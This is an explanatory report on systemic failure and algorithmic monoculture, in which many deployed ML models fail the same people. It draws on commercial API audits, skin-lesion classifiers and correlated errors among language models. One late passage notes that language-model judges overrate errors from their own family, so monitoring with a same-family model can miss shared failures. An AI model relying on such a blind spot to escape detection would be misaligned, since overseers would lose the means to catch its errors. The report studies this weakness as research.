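# Ecosystem-level analysis of deployed machine learning and systemic failure

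## What systemic failure is and how it is measured

Ecosystem-level analysis of machine learning follows one person's outcomes across all the decision-makers that person deals with, which may be models, firms or people. A team from Stanford, Northeastern and Chapman universities introduced the approach in 2023. Most research on the social effects of machine learning measures the accuracy or bias of a single model, but a job applicant's prospects depend on the combined decisions of several employers. The approach is mainly concerned with systemic failure, which occurs when every decision-maker under study fails the same person.

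*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) explains systemic failure with an example in which three firms recruit from a pool containing ten great candidates. Each firm wrongly rejects two of the ten, an error rate of 20%. If all three firms reject the same two candidates, those two get no offers. If no two firms reject the same candidate, six candidates get one rejection each, and all ten still have at least two firms that want them.

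An error rate is an average over people for a single firm, so it doesn't depend on which two people the firm wrongly rejects. Measures of group fairness, which compare a model's error rates between groups, have the same limitation. Suppose that five of the ten candidates are women and that each firm wrongly rejects one woman and one man. Every firm then has a 20% error rate for both sexes, which is perfect parity, whether the three firms all reject the same woman and the same man or each reject a different woman and a different man.

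A firm would also not find the problem in its own records, because they hold only its own decisions. Kathleen Creel, one of the study's authors, says in Stanford HAI's account of the work, *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), that software vendors may not know that their systems "are all failing the same people".

Toups and colleagues single out total failure because going from no acceptances to one usually matters far more to a person than going from one to two. Similarly, someone buying a voice assistant needs only one that understands her, and if the first does not, she can try another brand. A patient can ask for a second opinion. Switching doesn't help either of them if every alternative fails too.

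### Monoculture, for firms and for applicants

The worry that many decision-makers could go wrong together is older than the 2023 study. It is usually called algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) gave the subject its first formal treatment in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They asked whether decision-makers who all rely on the same algorithm are themselves worse off for it.

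Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from a common pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that a single vendor offers to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on the errors in the rankings, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if they both used their own evaluators. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can make every driver's journey slower.

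The harm falls on the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the first hires the algorithm's top candidate and the second gets the runner-up. With an independent ranking, the second firm would often still get its top choice. One of the two conditions is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice of either is better, on average, than its runner-up. The other is that a firm does better when the rival hiring before it uses a less accurate ranking, because more good candidates are left.

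In one three-candidate example, Kleinberg and Raghavan put firms' loss at about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds the loss in a more general version of the model. If candidates never have negative value, and each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, then self-interested firms' hires are worth at least half of the best achievable total, even in the worst case. A loss of half would still be large. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) shows that the advantage of independent evaluation grows with the number of firms. In its model, when many firms evaluate candidates independently and are not prone to extreme errors, almost all the hires are the best candidates, even though each firm judges poorly on its own.

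All of these results concern the quality of what firms get. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention applicants "locked out of the market" as a separate concern but do not analyse it. Bommasani, Creel, Jurafsky, Liang and Ananya Kumar studied that concern in 2022. They also broadened the term monoculture to include systems that are merely similar because their builders used the same training data or started from the same underlying model. They called the result they feared outcome homogenization, meaning that all decision-makers fail the same individuals or groups. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) keeps the broader sense of monoculture, defining it as reliance by many decision-makers on "the same or similar algorithms".

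The opening example needs care when the focus moves from firms to applicants, because it counts acceptances, not jobs. Peng and Garg point out that if firms have a fixed number of posts to fill, the method of evaluation affects who goes without a job but not how many people do. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make the same point in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* against the claim that monoculture shuts more people out of work. The point does not apply where supply is open-ended, as with voice assistants, because nobody loses the use of a product when it understands someone else.

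### The failure matrix

Ecosystem-level analysis is based on the failure matrix, a table with one row for each individual and one column for each decision-maker. A cell is 1 if that decision-maker failed that individual and 0 if it did not. The average of a column is that decision-maker's failure rate, which for a classifier is the ordinary error rate. An individual experiences systemic failure when every decision-maker fails them, so that their row is all 1s. The systemic failure rate is the share of rows that are all 1s.

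In the first version of the example, two of the ten candidates have rows of 1, 1, 1 and the other eight have rows of 0, 0, 0. In the second version, six candidates have a single 1 and four have none. Each column adds up to 2 in both tables, so an analyst who computes statistics from one column at a time cannot tell the tables apart.

What counts as a failure depends on the data. Toups and colleagues used test sets with correct answers, so they counted a wrong label as a failure, and each "individual" is one test item, such as a recording or a photograph. Hiring data seldom show who would have done the job well, so Bommasani and colleagues recorded only whether the screening software recommended each applicant. They define systemic rejection as an applicant getting no recommendation for any position she applied to, whether or not the rejections were mistakes.

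### How much shared failure to expect by chance

A raw systemic failure rate is hard to interpret. Three models that are each wrong half the time will all be wrong together on one item in eight even if their errors are independent. A high rate may therefore mean only that the models are inaccurate, and raw rates can't be compared directly between sets of models with different accuracies. To account for this, Toups and colleagues compared the observed rate with an independence baseline, which is the rate that would arise if every decision-maker kept its own failure rate but failed people independently of the others.

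Bommasani and colleagues describe the comparison in terms of people applying to three firms. The observed rate is how often all three firms reject the same applicant. The baseline is how often three randomly chosen applicants would all be rejected if each applied to a different firm. Each firm is equally strict in both cases, but in the baseline their decisions are about different people.

The arithmetic uses the Poisson-binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of heads when someone tosses several independent coins with different biases. Each decision-maker is a coin, and heads is a failure. The chance that all of them fail is the product of their failure rates. For the three firms it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, which is an average of 0.08 people in a pool of ten. Two people shut out is 25 times that. The second version of the example, with nobody shut out,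 is slightly better than chance, because firms whose mistakes never coincide are not independent either.

Toups and colleagues call outcomes homogeneous when it is more common for all systems to be right, and also for all to be wrong, than it would be if the systems erred independently. They found this pattern when they reanalysed an audit of three commercial speech services on DIGIT, a set of about 2,000 recordings of spoken digits. The error rates were 21.7% for Microsoft, 25.9% for IBM and 47.2% for Google. If the services erred independently, all three would be right on about 31% of the recordings, exactly one would be wrong on 47%, exactly two on 20% and all three on just under 3%. The actual shares of recordings that all three got right and that all three got wrong were both higher than this.

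Independence is an unrealistic assumption, since some recordings are noisier than others. Toups and colleagues chose it partly because it is simple and partly because they did not want the measure to depend on a judgment about which failures were reasonable. In their view, how hard an item is depends on the observer. An image that one class of model gets wrong may be easy for another, or for a person, so a baseline that adjusted for difficulty would have to adopt some observer's idea of what is hard.

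That is a fair reason, but an excess over the baseline shows only that failures coincide, not why. A recording full of static could cause three systems with nothing in common to fail, and it would add to the excess just as a flaw in shared training data would. The cause makes little difference to a person whom no service can understand, but anyone who wants to blame monoculture needs to know it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that a baseline that accounts for difficulty can shrink the apparent excess or even reverse it.

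### Ratio and gap

The 2022 paper divided the observed systemic failure rate by the baseline, which is the product of the decision-makers' failure rates. A ratio of 1 means that systemic failure is as common as it would be if failures were independent, and a higher ratio means that it is more common. The group version multiplies together each group's failure rates at the different decision-makers, then uses the average of these products across groups in place of the observed rate.

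The obvious alternative is to subtract. The two methods can give very different results, as a comparison of DIGIT with FLUENT, a larger set of spoken commands from the same audit, shows. Toups and colleagues published the error rates and observed rates in the table below. The last three rows are this report's own calculations from those figures.

| | DIGIT | FLUENT |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | about 2,000 | about 30,000 |
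| Error rates of the three services | 0.217, 0.259, 0.472 | 0.019, 0.025, 0.081 |
| All three wrong, observed | 0.129 | 0.01 |
| All three wrong, if independent | 0.027 | 0.00004 |
| Ratio of observed to independent | about 4.9 | roughly 260 |
| Gap between them | 0.10 | 0.01 |

FLUENT is more than fifty times worse than DIGIT when measured by the ratio, but DIGIT is ten times worse when measured by the gap. If failures were independent, about 53 recordings in DIGIT would be shared failures, compared with about 258 observed. In FLUENT, about one would be expected, compared with about 300 observed. When the expected number is that small, the ratio is very sensitive to individual failures. Each extra shared failure adds nearly 1 to the ratio for FLUENT, but only about 0.02 for DIGIT. FLUENT's ratio of 260 is also approximate because the published rate of 0.01 is rounded.

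The accuracy of the services limits both measures. A systemic failure requires all three services to be wrong, so the systemic failure rate cannot exceed the lowest of their error rates. However closely the services' mistakes coincide, the ratio on DIGIT cannot exceed about 8, so it cannot reach 260. The gap on FLUENT cannot exceed 0.019, so it cannot reach 0.10.

Toups and colleagues found the same conflict between measures within a single dataset. FER+ is a collection of photographs of faces, each with emotion labels from ten people. To test whether ambiguous pictures explain why models fail together, the researchers sorted the photographs by how much those ten people disagreed. Measured as a gap, the excess of shared failure grew as disagreement rose. Measured as a ratio, it was greatest where the labellers agreed most, which supports the opposite conclusion. Models make fewer errors on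 the clear pictures, so the baseline there is lower and the ratio can be higher.

The gap is better for estimating how many more people are affected than chance would produce, and the ratio is better for measuring how far the failures depart from independence. Both are hard to interpret without the failure rates. A simpler measure that also helps is the share of the most accurate service's errors that the other two services also get wrong. This share is about 59% on DIGIT and about 53% on FLUENT, so a speaker misheard by the best service has a similar chance of being misheard by both of the others on either dataset.

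## Failures shared by commercial systems

DIGIT and FLUENT are two of the eleven datasets that Toups and colleagues examined in 2023. All eleven come from a three-year audit of commercial prediction services, which Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) describe in *HAPI* (History of APIs). These services take an input, such as a photograph, from a customer's software and return a label. Chen and colleagues sent each service the same test items in 2020, 2021 and 2022 and recorded the labels.

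The 2023 study used the three tasks in the audit that have a single correct label for each item. Google, IBM and Microsoft supplied the services that recognise spoken commands. Amazon, Baidu and Google supplied those for sentiment analysis, which classifies reviews as positive or negative. Face++, Google and Microsoft supplied those that identify the emotion on a face. Toups and colleagues dropped a twelfth dataset because it contained conflicting answers from the same service for the same item number.

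### Test items in place of people

Toups and colleagues sum up their main finding as "some users are exclusively misclassified by all models available". The "users" are items in standard test sets, and the "models available" are the three audited for each task. The text items are reviews of films, restaurants, deliveries and goods. The face images came from search engine queries such as "happy faces".

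Counting failures on individual items is a poor way to measure harm to people. Someone whose voice assistant mishears one digit can repeat it, and a restaurant reviewer loses nothing when software misjudges the review's tone. A shared failure would shut a speaker out only if all the services also kept failing on her other recordings, and Toups and colleagues counted recordings, not speakers. Connor Toups told Stanford HAI that the team did not know where the systems were used or by whom, so it could not show how the failures affected anyone's life. The 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues follows real job applicants instead.

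Customers also had more than three systems to choose from. Chen and colleagues ran a free open-source program on each dataset for comparison. On DIGIT, it got 60% of the recordings right, while Google's paid service got 53% right in 2022.

### The results on eleven datasets

The table lists the datasets from highest to lowest systemic failure rate. Toups and colleagues published the error rates and observed rates. The independence baseline in the last column is this report's own calculation.

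| Dataset | Items | Lowest error rate of the three | All three wrong, observed | All three wrong, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPW | 31,500 faces | 0.272 | 0.181 | 0.036 |
| AFNET | 287,400 faces | 0.277 | 0.178 | 0.032 |
| RAFDB | 15,300 faces | 0.283 | 0.152 | 0.038 |
| DIGIT | 2,000 spoken digits | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.027 |
| FER+ | 6,400 faces | 0.156 | 0.066 | 0.016 |
| WAIMAI | 12,000 delivery reviews | 0.110 | 0.065 | 0.003 |
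| IMDB | 25,000 film reviews | 0.136 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| SHOP | 62,800 product reviews | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.0009 |
| YELP | 20,000 restaurant reviews | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| FLUENT | 30,000 spoken commands | 0.019 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| AMNIST | 30,000 spoken digits | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

Systemic failure rates ranged from 0.002 to 0.181 and exceeded the independence baseline on all eleven datasets. Toups and colleagues found that the share of items all three services got right also exceeded its baseline on all of them. Outcomes were therefore homogeneous on every dataset, whether text, speech or images.

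On most of the datasets, the other two services both failed on about half of the items that the most accurate service got wrong. AMNIST is the clearest exception, at roughly one in eight. Toups and colleagues report that a failure by the most accurate service raised the chance that both of the others failed by about 37 percentage points, while a failure by the least accurate raised it by only about 16. They call this "leader following". Much of the difference is arithmetic, though, because the items that all three services get wrong are the same in both calculations, and they make up a larger share of the most accurate service's errors, which are fewer.

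The rates of shared failure for YELP and IMDB understate how often the two usable services failed together. The third service, Baidu's, labelled only about 51% of the English reviews in these datasets correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and few customers would have chosen it for English text. Including it can only lower the number of items that every service gets wrong.

These results cover services from 2020 to 2022, but newer systems also fail on the same inputs as one another. N-version programming aims to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program, in the hope that their versions will not share bugs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applies this method to 48 versions written by AI agents. At least two versions failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

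### What happened when a service improved

The audit covers three years, so Toups and colleagues could also check whether shared failures disappear as services improve. They looked at every case in which a service's accuracy on a dataset rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. Judging by the yearly accuracies Chen and colleagues published, there were only about eleven such cases, since many services barely changed.

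On average across the updates, shared failures made up 27% of the errors a service had made in the first year but only 10% of the errors it fixed. If fixes had fallen evenly across the errors, the two percentages would have been equal. The updates mostly helped with items that the other two services already got right. Toups and colleagues tried six thresholds for what counts as an improvement, and the pattern held for all of them.

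The main example is Amazon's sentiment service on WAIMAI, a set of Chinese delivery reviews. Its accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.9% between 2020 and 2021, while the accuracy of Baidu and Google stayed the same. Reviews that both competitors got wrong made up 36.7% of Amazon's errors in 2020 but only 11.6% of its fixes. The update fixed 78 systemic failures but created 78 new ones, because Amazon began misclassifying reviews that Baidu and Google were already getting wrong.

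The introduction to the 2023 paper puts this differently, stating that 0 of Amazon's 303 improvements were on reviews that all the other models had failed. Both numbers are net figures. The published percentages imply that the update corrected errors on about 670 reviews and introduced errors on about 370, for a net gain of roughly 300. Among the reviews that all the other models had failed, it corrected 78 errors and introduced 78, so the systemic failure rate didn't change.

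By the same arithmetic, which is this report's own, Amazon fixed about 60% of the errors that it alone had been making and about 10% of the errors that all three services shared. This gap is not very surprising, because a review that two competitors label correctly is within reach of the technology of the day, while a review that all three mislabel may not be. Toups and colleagues also found that when a service got worse, its new errors fell disproportionately on items that the other services were already getting wrong. Both findings fit the idea that some items are harder than others for all such systems. Even so, ordinary product updates did little to reduce systemic failure in these data.

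### Skin lesions

A missed cancer can be fatal, unlike a misread review, so Toups and colleagues repeated the analysis on Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced this set of 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford clinics. Doctors had biopsied every lesion, so laboratory results establish whether each one was malignant or benign. The set has 208 images of light skin, 241 of medium skin and 207 of dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues matched the light and dark groups for diagnosis and for the patients' age and sex.

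Toups and colleagues compared two models, ModelDerm and DeepDerm, with two dermatologists who judged the same photographs. A systemic failure here is a photograph that both models, or both doctors, got wrong. The members of each pair were both right or both wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and the doctors' outcomes were more homogeneous than the models'. The doctors already shared failures, so replacing them with these models would not have introduced the problem.

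The models' systemic failure rate varied with skin tone. It was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline on the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it on the lightest. The doctors' homogeneity did not vary significantly between the groups, but their accuracy did. The majority verdict of the three dermatologists in the original study was correct for 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin.

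The groups are small, so an excess of 8.2 points is about 17 images and a shortfall of 1.5 points is about three. With only two models, the result could also depend heavily on how readily each one labels a lesion malignant. Daneshjou and colleagues report that ModelDerm caught 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin, while DeepDerm caught 69% and 23%. Both models therefore labeled most cancers on dark skin benign. Two models that nearly always label lesions benign will usually both be wrong on cancers and both be right on other lesions, even if nothing else connects their errors. Toups and colleagues left a third model out of their main analysis partly because it labeled almost every lesion benign.

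A rough calculation suggests that this could account for most of the excess. Both models did little better than chance at telling cancers from benign lesions on dark skin, so they probably flagged benign lesions at about the same rate as cancers. Suppose that ModelDerm wrongly flagged 10% of the benign lesions and DeepDerm 23%. Even if the models erred independently among the cancers and independently among the benign lesions, their systemic failure rate would be about 7.5 percentage points above the baseline. These false-alarm rates are this report's assumptions, and the published rates might give a different result. If this explanation is right, most of the excess comes from where each developer set the threshold for flagging a lesion, which is easier to correct than a flaw in what the models have learned.

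Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tested four newer models on DDI and found accuracy gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 between skin tones. The gaps had no consistent direction, and one model did worst on the lightest skin. The researchers warn that their test groups, of 55 to 77 images each, are too small for firm claims about direction. Before testing, they trained a simple classifier on part of DDI, whereas the models in the 2023 study had not been trained on any of it. They also measured each model's accuracy separately, so their results don't show whether the models failed on the same images.

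### Are some cases just harder?

DIGIT and AMNIST both consist of people saying digits, and the same three services processed both. All three services failed on the same recordings in 12.9% of DIGIT and 0.2% of AMNIST. The DIGIT recordings have a sampling rate of 8 kHz and the AMNIST recordings 48 kHz, so DIGIT preserves much less of the sound. Background noise doesn't explain the gap, since Chen and colleagues note that the speech datasets contain almost none. The datasets also differ in other ways, including the speakers' accents, but the comparison makes it plausible that the recordings themselves account for much of the shared failure.

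Toups and colleagues tested this idea, which they call example difficulty, in three ways. They first sorted the FER+ faces by how much the ten labellers disagreed. Shared failures were more common on the disputed faces, but they exceeded the baseline even where people were nearly unanimous. The researchers also looked at a random sample of the shared failures and had no trouble labelling them. Ambiguity to people is therefore only part of the explanation. Labeller disagreement is also an imperfect measure, because the correct label in FER+ is the one that most labellers chose. If six of the ten saw fear and four saw surprise, a service that answers "surprise" is counted as wrong even though four people gave the same answer.

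For the second test, the researchers divided the DDI images by whether the two dermatologists had classified them correctly. On the 356 images that both doctors got right, the two models' results matched the independence baseline almost exactly. On the 155 that both doctors got wrong, the models were wrong together more often than the baseline predicts, as expected if those lesions are hard for everyone. But the models were also right together more often than predicted, which puzzled the researchers. They speculate that these images offer few useful cues, so both models rely on the same narrow set of features. A shared tendency to answer "benign" could produce the same pattern. The researchers caution against generalising from so few images and only two doctors.

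The third test used a mathematical model in which a fraction α of the items are hard for every service and the rest are easy. A service with an overall error rate of f has an error rate of (1 + Δ)f on hard items and (1 − αΔ/(1 − α))f on easy ones, which keeps its overall rate at f. Within each group, the services still err independently. Toups and colleagues looked for the values of α and Δ that best fit the observed results on each dataset. In most cases, the best fit made 20% or 30% of the items hard, with error rates on those items two to five times the overall rate.

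RAFDB shows how much this can explain. The services' error rates on it are 0.283, 0.343 and 0.388, so if their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 0.038 of the faces. The observed rate is 0.152, four times as high. Suppose that 30% of the faces are hard, and that each service's error rate on them is 2.4 times its average. Its error rate on the other 70% must then be 0.4 times its average. This gives error rates of about 0.68, 0.82 and 0.93 on the hard faces, and 0.11, 0.14 and 0.16 on the easy ones. If errors are independent within each group, all three services are wrong on about 52% of the hard faces and 0.2% of the easy ones, or 0.158 of the whole set. The effect is large because multiplying each of three error rates by 2.4 multiplies their product by almost 14. This calculation is the report's own, and its values were chosen to come close to the observed rate.

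Toups and colleagues regard the values they needed as "quite extreme", since about a quarter of the items would have to be some 3.5 times as hard as average. What counts as extreme is hard to judge without an independent measure of difficulty. A close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model has two adjustable values and only two independent numbers to fit. The results for a dataset consist of four shares, for items that none, one, two or all three of the services got wrong. Those shares must add up to one, and the services' error rates fix the average number of failures per item, which leaves only two of the shares free to vary.

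Even a perfect fit would not show why some items are hard. Suppose every service does badly on the same 30% of the faces in RAFDB. Those faces might be blurred, or they might be clear but belong to people of a kind missing from all three companies' training photographs. α and Δ could be identical in the two cases, and so could the failure matrix. The model assumes that the same items are hard for all the services, and Toups and colleagues point out that this agreement could itself result from how the services were built.

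The particular mistakes that systems make might help to show why they fail together, because difficulty explains why several systems are wrong more easily than why they all give the same wrong answer. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real patient cases, nearly all with X-rays or other images. All seven failed 11 of the cases, whereas their individual pass rates would imply about six if they failed independently. Doctors had picked the cases because they expected AI systems to fail them, so the proportion that all seven failed is not an estimate of how often such systems fail together in ordinary use. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign of shared training data. However, they had built several of the wrong options from answers that the systems gave when shown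 no options, which made agreement on a wrong answer more likely.

Toups and colleagues expected shared training data and underlying models to partly explain their results. They could not test this because the companies had disclosed too little about how they built their services.

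## Whether shared foundation models cause shared failures

The component-sharing hypothesis was proposed in a 2022 paper on outcome homogenization, before anyone had looked for systemic failure in commercial services. It holds that systems built from the same data or models will fail the same people more often. Foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, make the hypothesis pressing. Training one is so expensive that many companies adapt someone else's, so a bank's credit check and an employer's CV filter may come from different vendors but be built on the same model.

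Companies usually train the shared model further themselves. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows why this may not be enough to prevent shared failures. Let q be the chance that a system built on a given foundation model fails a particular person. If k firms start from separately trained foundation models, the chance that all of them fail her is the kth power of the average of q. If they all start from the same one, the chance is the average of q^k, which is at least as large.

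Suppose one foundation model in five makes every system built on it fail a particular person, while systems built on the others always get her right. Any single firm then fails her with probability 0.2. The probability that three firms all fail her is 0.2³, or 0.008, if they use separate foundation models, and 0.2 if they use the same one.

Sharing a foundation model does no harm in this calculation if q is the same for every foundation model, as it might be for a recording full of static. The hypothesis therefore depends on how much separately built models differ in which inputs they fail on.

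### Experiments with shared data and shared models

The 2022 paper tested the effect of shared training data using two datasets: German Credit, a small standard dataset of loan applicants, and ACS PUMS, a set of individual records from a US census survey. The models either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from its own sample, drawn from the same distribution. Over 25 trials, sharing a sample generally raised the ratio of observed to expected systemic failure. Error rates stayed nearly equal, so a change in accuracy did not explain the higher ratio.

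The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups. This makes sense if the quirks of a sample affect which members of a group a model gets wrong more than how many. The experiment is good evidence for the hypothesis because the researchers changed the component themselves, but it covers only tables of personal records.

The tests of shared models gave mixed results. The researchers adapted two foundation models, CLIP for images and RoBERTa for text, to several tasks each. They used linear probing, which trains only a simple classifier on the unchanged model's output, and finetuning, which adjusts all the parameters. For text, they also tried BitFit, which adjusts only the bias terms (constants that the network adds at each layer) and leaves 99.92% of the parameters unchanged. For images, they also trained models from scratch, without a foundation model.

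The models trained from scratch had the most homogeneous outcomes, though they should have had the least homogeneous if sharing causes homogenization. Linear probing produced more homogeneous outcomes than finetuning for both images and text, as the hypothesis predicts. But BitFit's outcomes were about as homogeneous as finetuning's, although BitFit shares almost every parameter.

The number of shared parameters is therefore a poor guide to shared failures, probably because the internal representation matters more. If a foundation model represents two faces identically, linear probing can't separate them for any task. Finetuning and BitFit can both change the representation, even though BitFit changes very few parameters. The result for models trained from scratch needs a different explanation. Perhaps models trained only on a small dataset rely on the same crude cues, and broad pretraining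 removes some of the resulting failures. Sharing a foundation model would then lead to fewer shared failures than training each model from scratch.

The adapted models also did different tasks, so they did not represent competing products. The results are therefore more informative about whether one person fares badly across several kinds of decision than about whether someone rejected by one lender can succeed with the next.

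### Language models that make the same mistakes

Hundreds of language models now answer the same test questions, which allows much larger comparisons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers of 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on a leaderboard hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Both leaderboards use multiple-choice exam questions, about 14,000 on HELM and 12,000 on Hugging Face.

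Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. HELM questions have three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

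Common origins explain part of the agreement between models. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The published coefficients imply that two HELM models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy would add only about 5 points.

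The component-sharing hypothesis does not easily explain the effect of accuracy, because the effect holds between models from different companies. Those models may still have learned from much of the same web text, but developers rarely disclose enough to check this. Models may also be related in ways that outsiders don't know about. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

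In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their similarity score is based on the share of questions on which two models choose the same option, right or wrong. They subtracted the agreement expected by chance given the models' accuracies, then divided by the largest value this difference could take. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them by chance, including 64% where both are right. If they actually agree on 80%, the score is (0.800 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

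Both calculations of chance agreement assume that all the wrong options are equally tempting, but exam writers rarely manage to make them so. Suppose that 75% of mistaken answers to a question go to one option, 15% to another and 10% to the third. Two mistaken models that choose independently in these proportions will agree about 60% of the time, which is the average that Kim and colleagues observed on HELM. This might also explain why accurate models agree more, since the questions they still miss may have one especially tempting wrong option. An error in the answer key would have a similar effect, because good models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

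Agreement on wrong answers also differs from systemic failure. Two models could give the same wrong answer whenever they both miss a question, yet seldom miss the same question. With only two possible outcomes, such as reject or interview, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the measure is not useful.

Kim and colleagues came closer to the failure matrix with a simulation. They had 20 language models score 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, then imagined firms that advertise the same job and each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, however many firms there were, because all the firms would interview the same quarter.

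Using different models reduced exclusion a great deal, but exclusion remained far above the level expected if firms' decisions were independent. Restricting firms to models from one company, or to the latest model from each company, raised exclusion only a little above the level for randomly chosen models. Some of the exclusion may be justified because some CVs suit the job badly. The newest models in the simulation date from 2024.

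Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, reached a milder conclusion. They tested 50 language models, including leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt. The models resembled one another, but people were rarely excluded with no recourse. Changing the prompt also somewhat changed a single model's predictions, so firms that share a foundation model may still reach different decisions.

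The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, each firm rejects 75% of applicants, so applicants are much more likely to be rejected by every firm than if each rejected only a few. The number of models also matters, because adding a model can lower but not raise the share of people whom every model fails.

Models also resemble one another in their answers to open-ended prompts. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from 23 models in 13 languages, using a similarity score on which identical texts get 1. For answers to the same prompt, the average score was 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between different people. It was 0.857 between answers from a single model, so switching models added some variety. However, these prompts have no right answer, and two models that write alike may still reject different applicants.

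### Adding difficulty to the null model

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two leaderboards, with 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face, to see how much of the agreement would remain under a different null model, meaning a different assumption about how often models with no special connection would agree.

Their null model comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. It gives each model j an ability θ_j, and each item i an easiness d_i and a value a_i for how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that model j gets item i right is Φ(a_iθ_j + d_i), where Φ converts any number into a probability. Once these values are fixed, the models succeed or fail independently. This null model gives every item its own difficulty, whereas Toups and colleagues allowed only two levels.

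Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the null model could also account for how tempting a particular wrong option is. They then subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and checked whether the differences were still correlated across models. When the null model gave every item the same difficulty, the differences were strongly correlated, in line with the earlier studies. When difficulty could vary by item, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

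This does not prove that the models are independent, because a flexible enough null model can reproduce any pattern of agreement. Jo and colleagues prove this by defining a separate type of question for every possible combination of successes and failures. Within each type, every model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so the models count as independent there. Mixing the types in the right proportions then reproduces the data exactly. Even two copies of the same model would count as independent under such a null model.

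The analyst also has to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When Jo and colleagues fitted the null model to OpenAI's models alone, those models looked unrelated, although they probably share architectures and training data. The null model had classed the questions they all missed as very hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right.

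They confirmed this with their own models, which they trained to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The forests looked uncorrelated when analysed alone, but correlated once the researchers added logistic regressions, neural networks and finally 25 artificial models that succeeded at random. Adding the random models also shows that a comparison set can be too varied. Models that fail at random make every item look about equally hard, so failures that models share because an item is difficult can be mistaken for monoculture.

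To look for patterns that the difficulty model missed, Jo and colleagues estimated two abilities for each language model instead of one. On HELM, the two abilities together added little information beyond overall accuracy. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters. Specialisation in subjects such as mathematics did not explain the clusters, but they corresponded to the models' contributors, families and development methods. Jo and colleagues conclude that the Hugging Face models show some monoculture. They leave the question open for HELM, whose models may be too alike for any monoculture to be visible.

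The component-sharing hypothesis predicts these clusters, but they can't show which component is responsible, because models in one family tend to share an architecture, training data and a development method. The 2022 experiment on shared data remains the better evidence of cause. The leaderboards suggest that something similar happens among language models, though the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the null model.

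### What a test of one model leaves out

Testing one foundation model can't show whether rival models fail on the same inputs or whether the model's failures will persist in products that other companies build on it. The second limit matters because, in the 2022 experiments, the method of adaptation changed how homogeneous the outcomes were.

Using one language model to grade another can hide failures they share, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or with the same architecture. A company that monitors its systems with a model from the same family therefore risks missing the errors they share.

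An evaluation across models has to keep each model's result on each item. Leaderboards already collect these results, and Kim and colleagues urge leaderboard developers to track correlations between models as well as scores. It is also worth keeping the wrong answers and each model's developer, base model, training data where known, adaptation method and prompt. Without the details about each model, nobody can check whether models with shared components tend to fail together.

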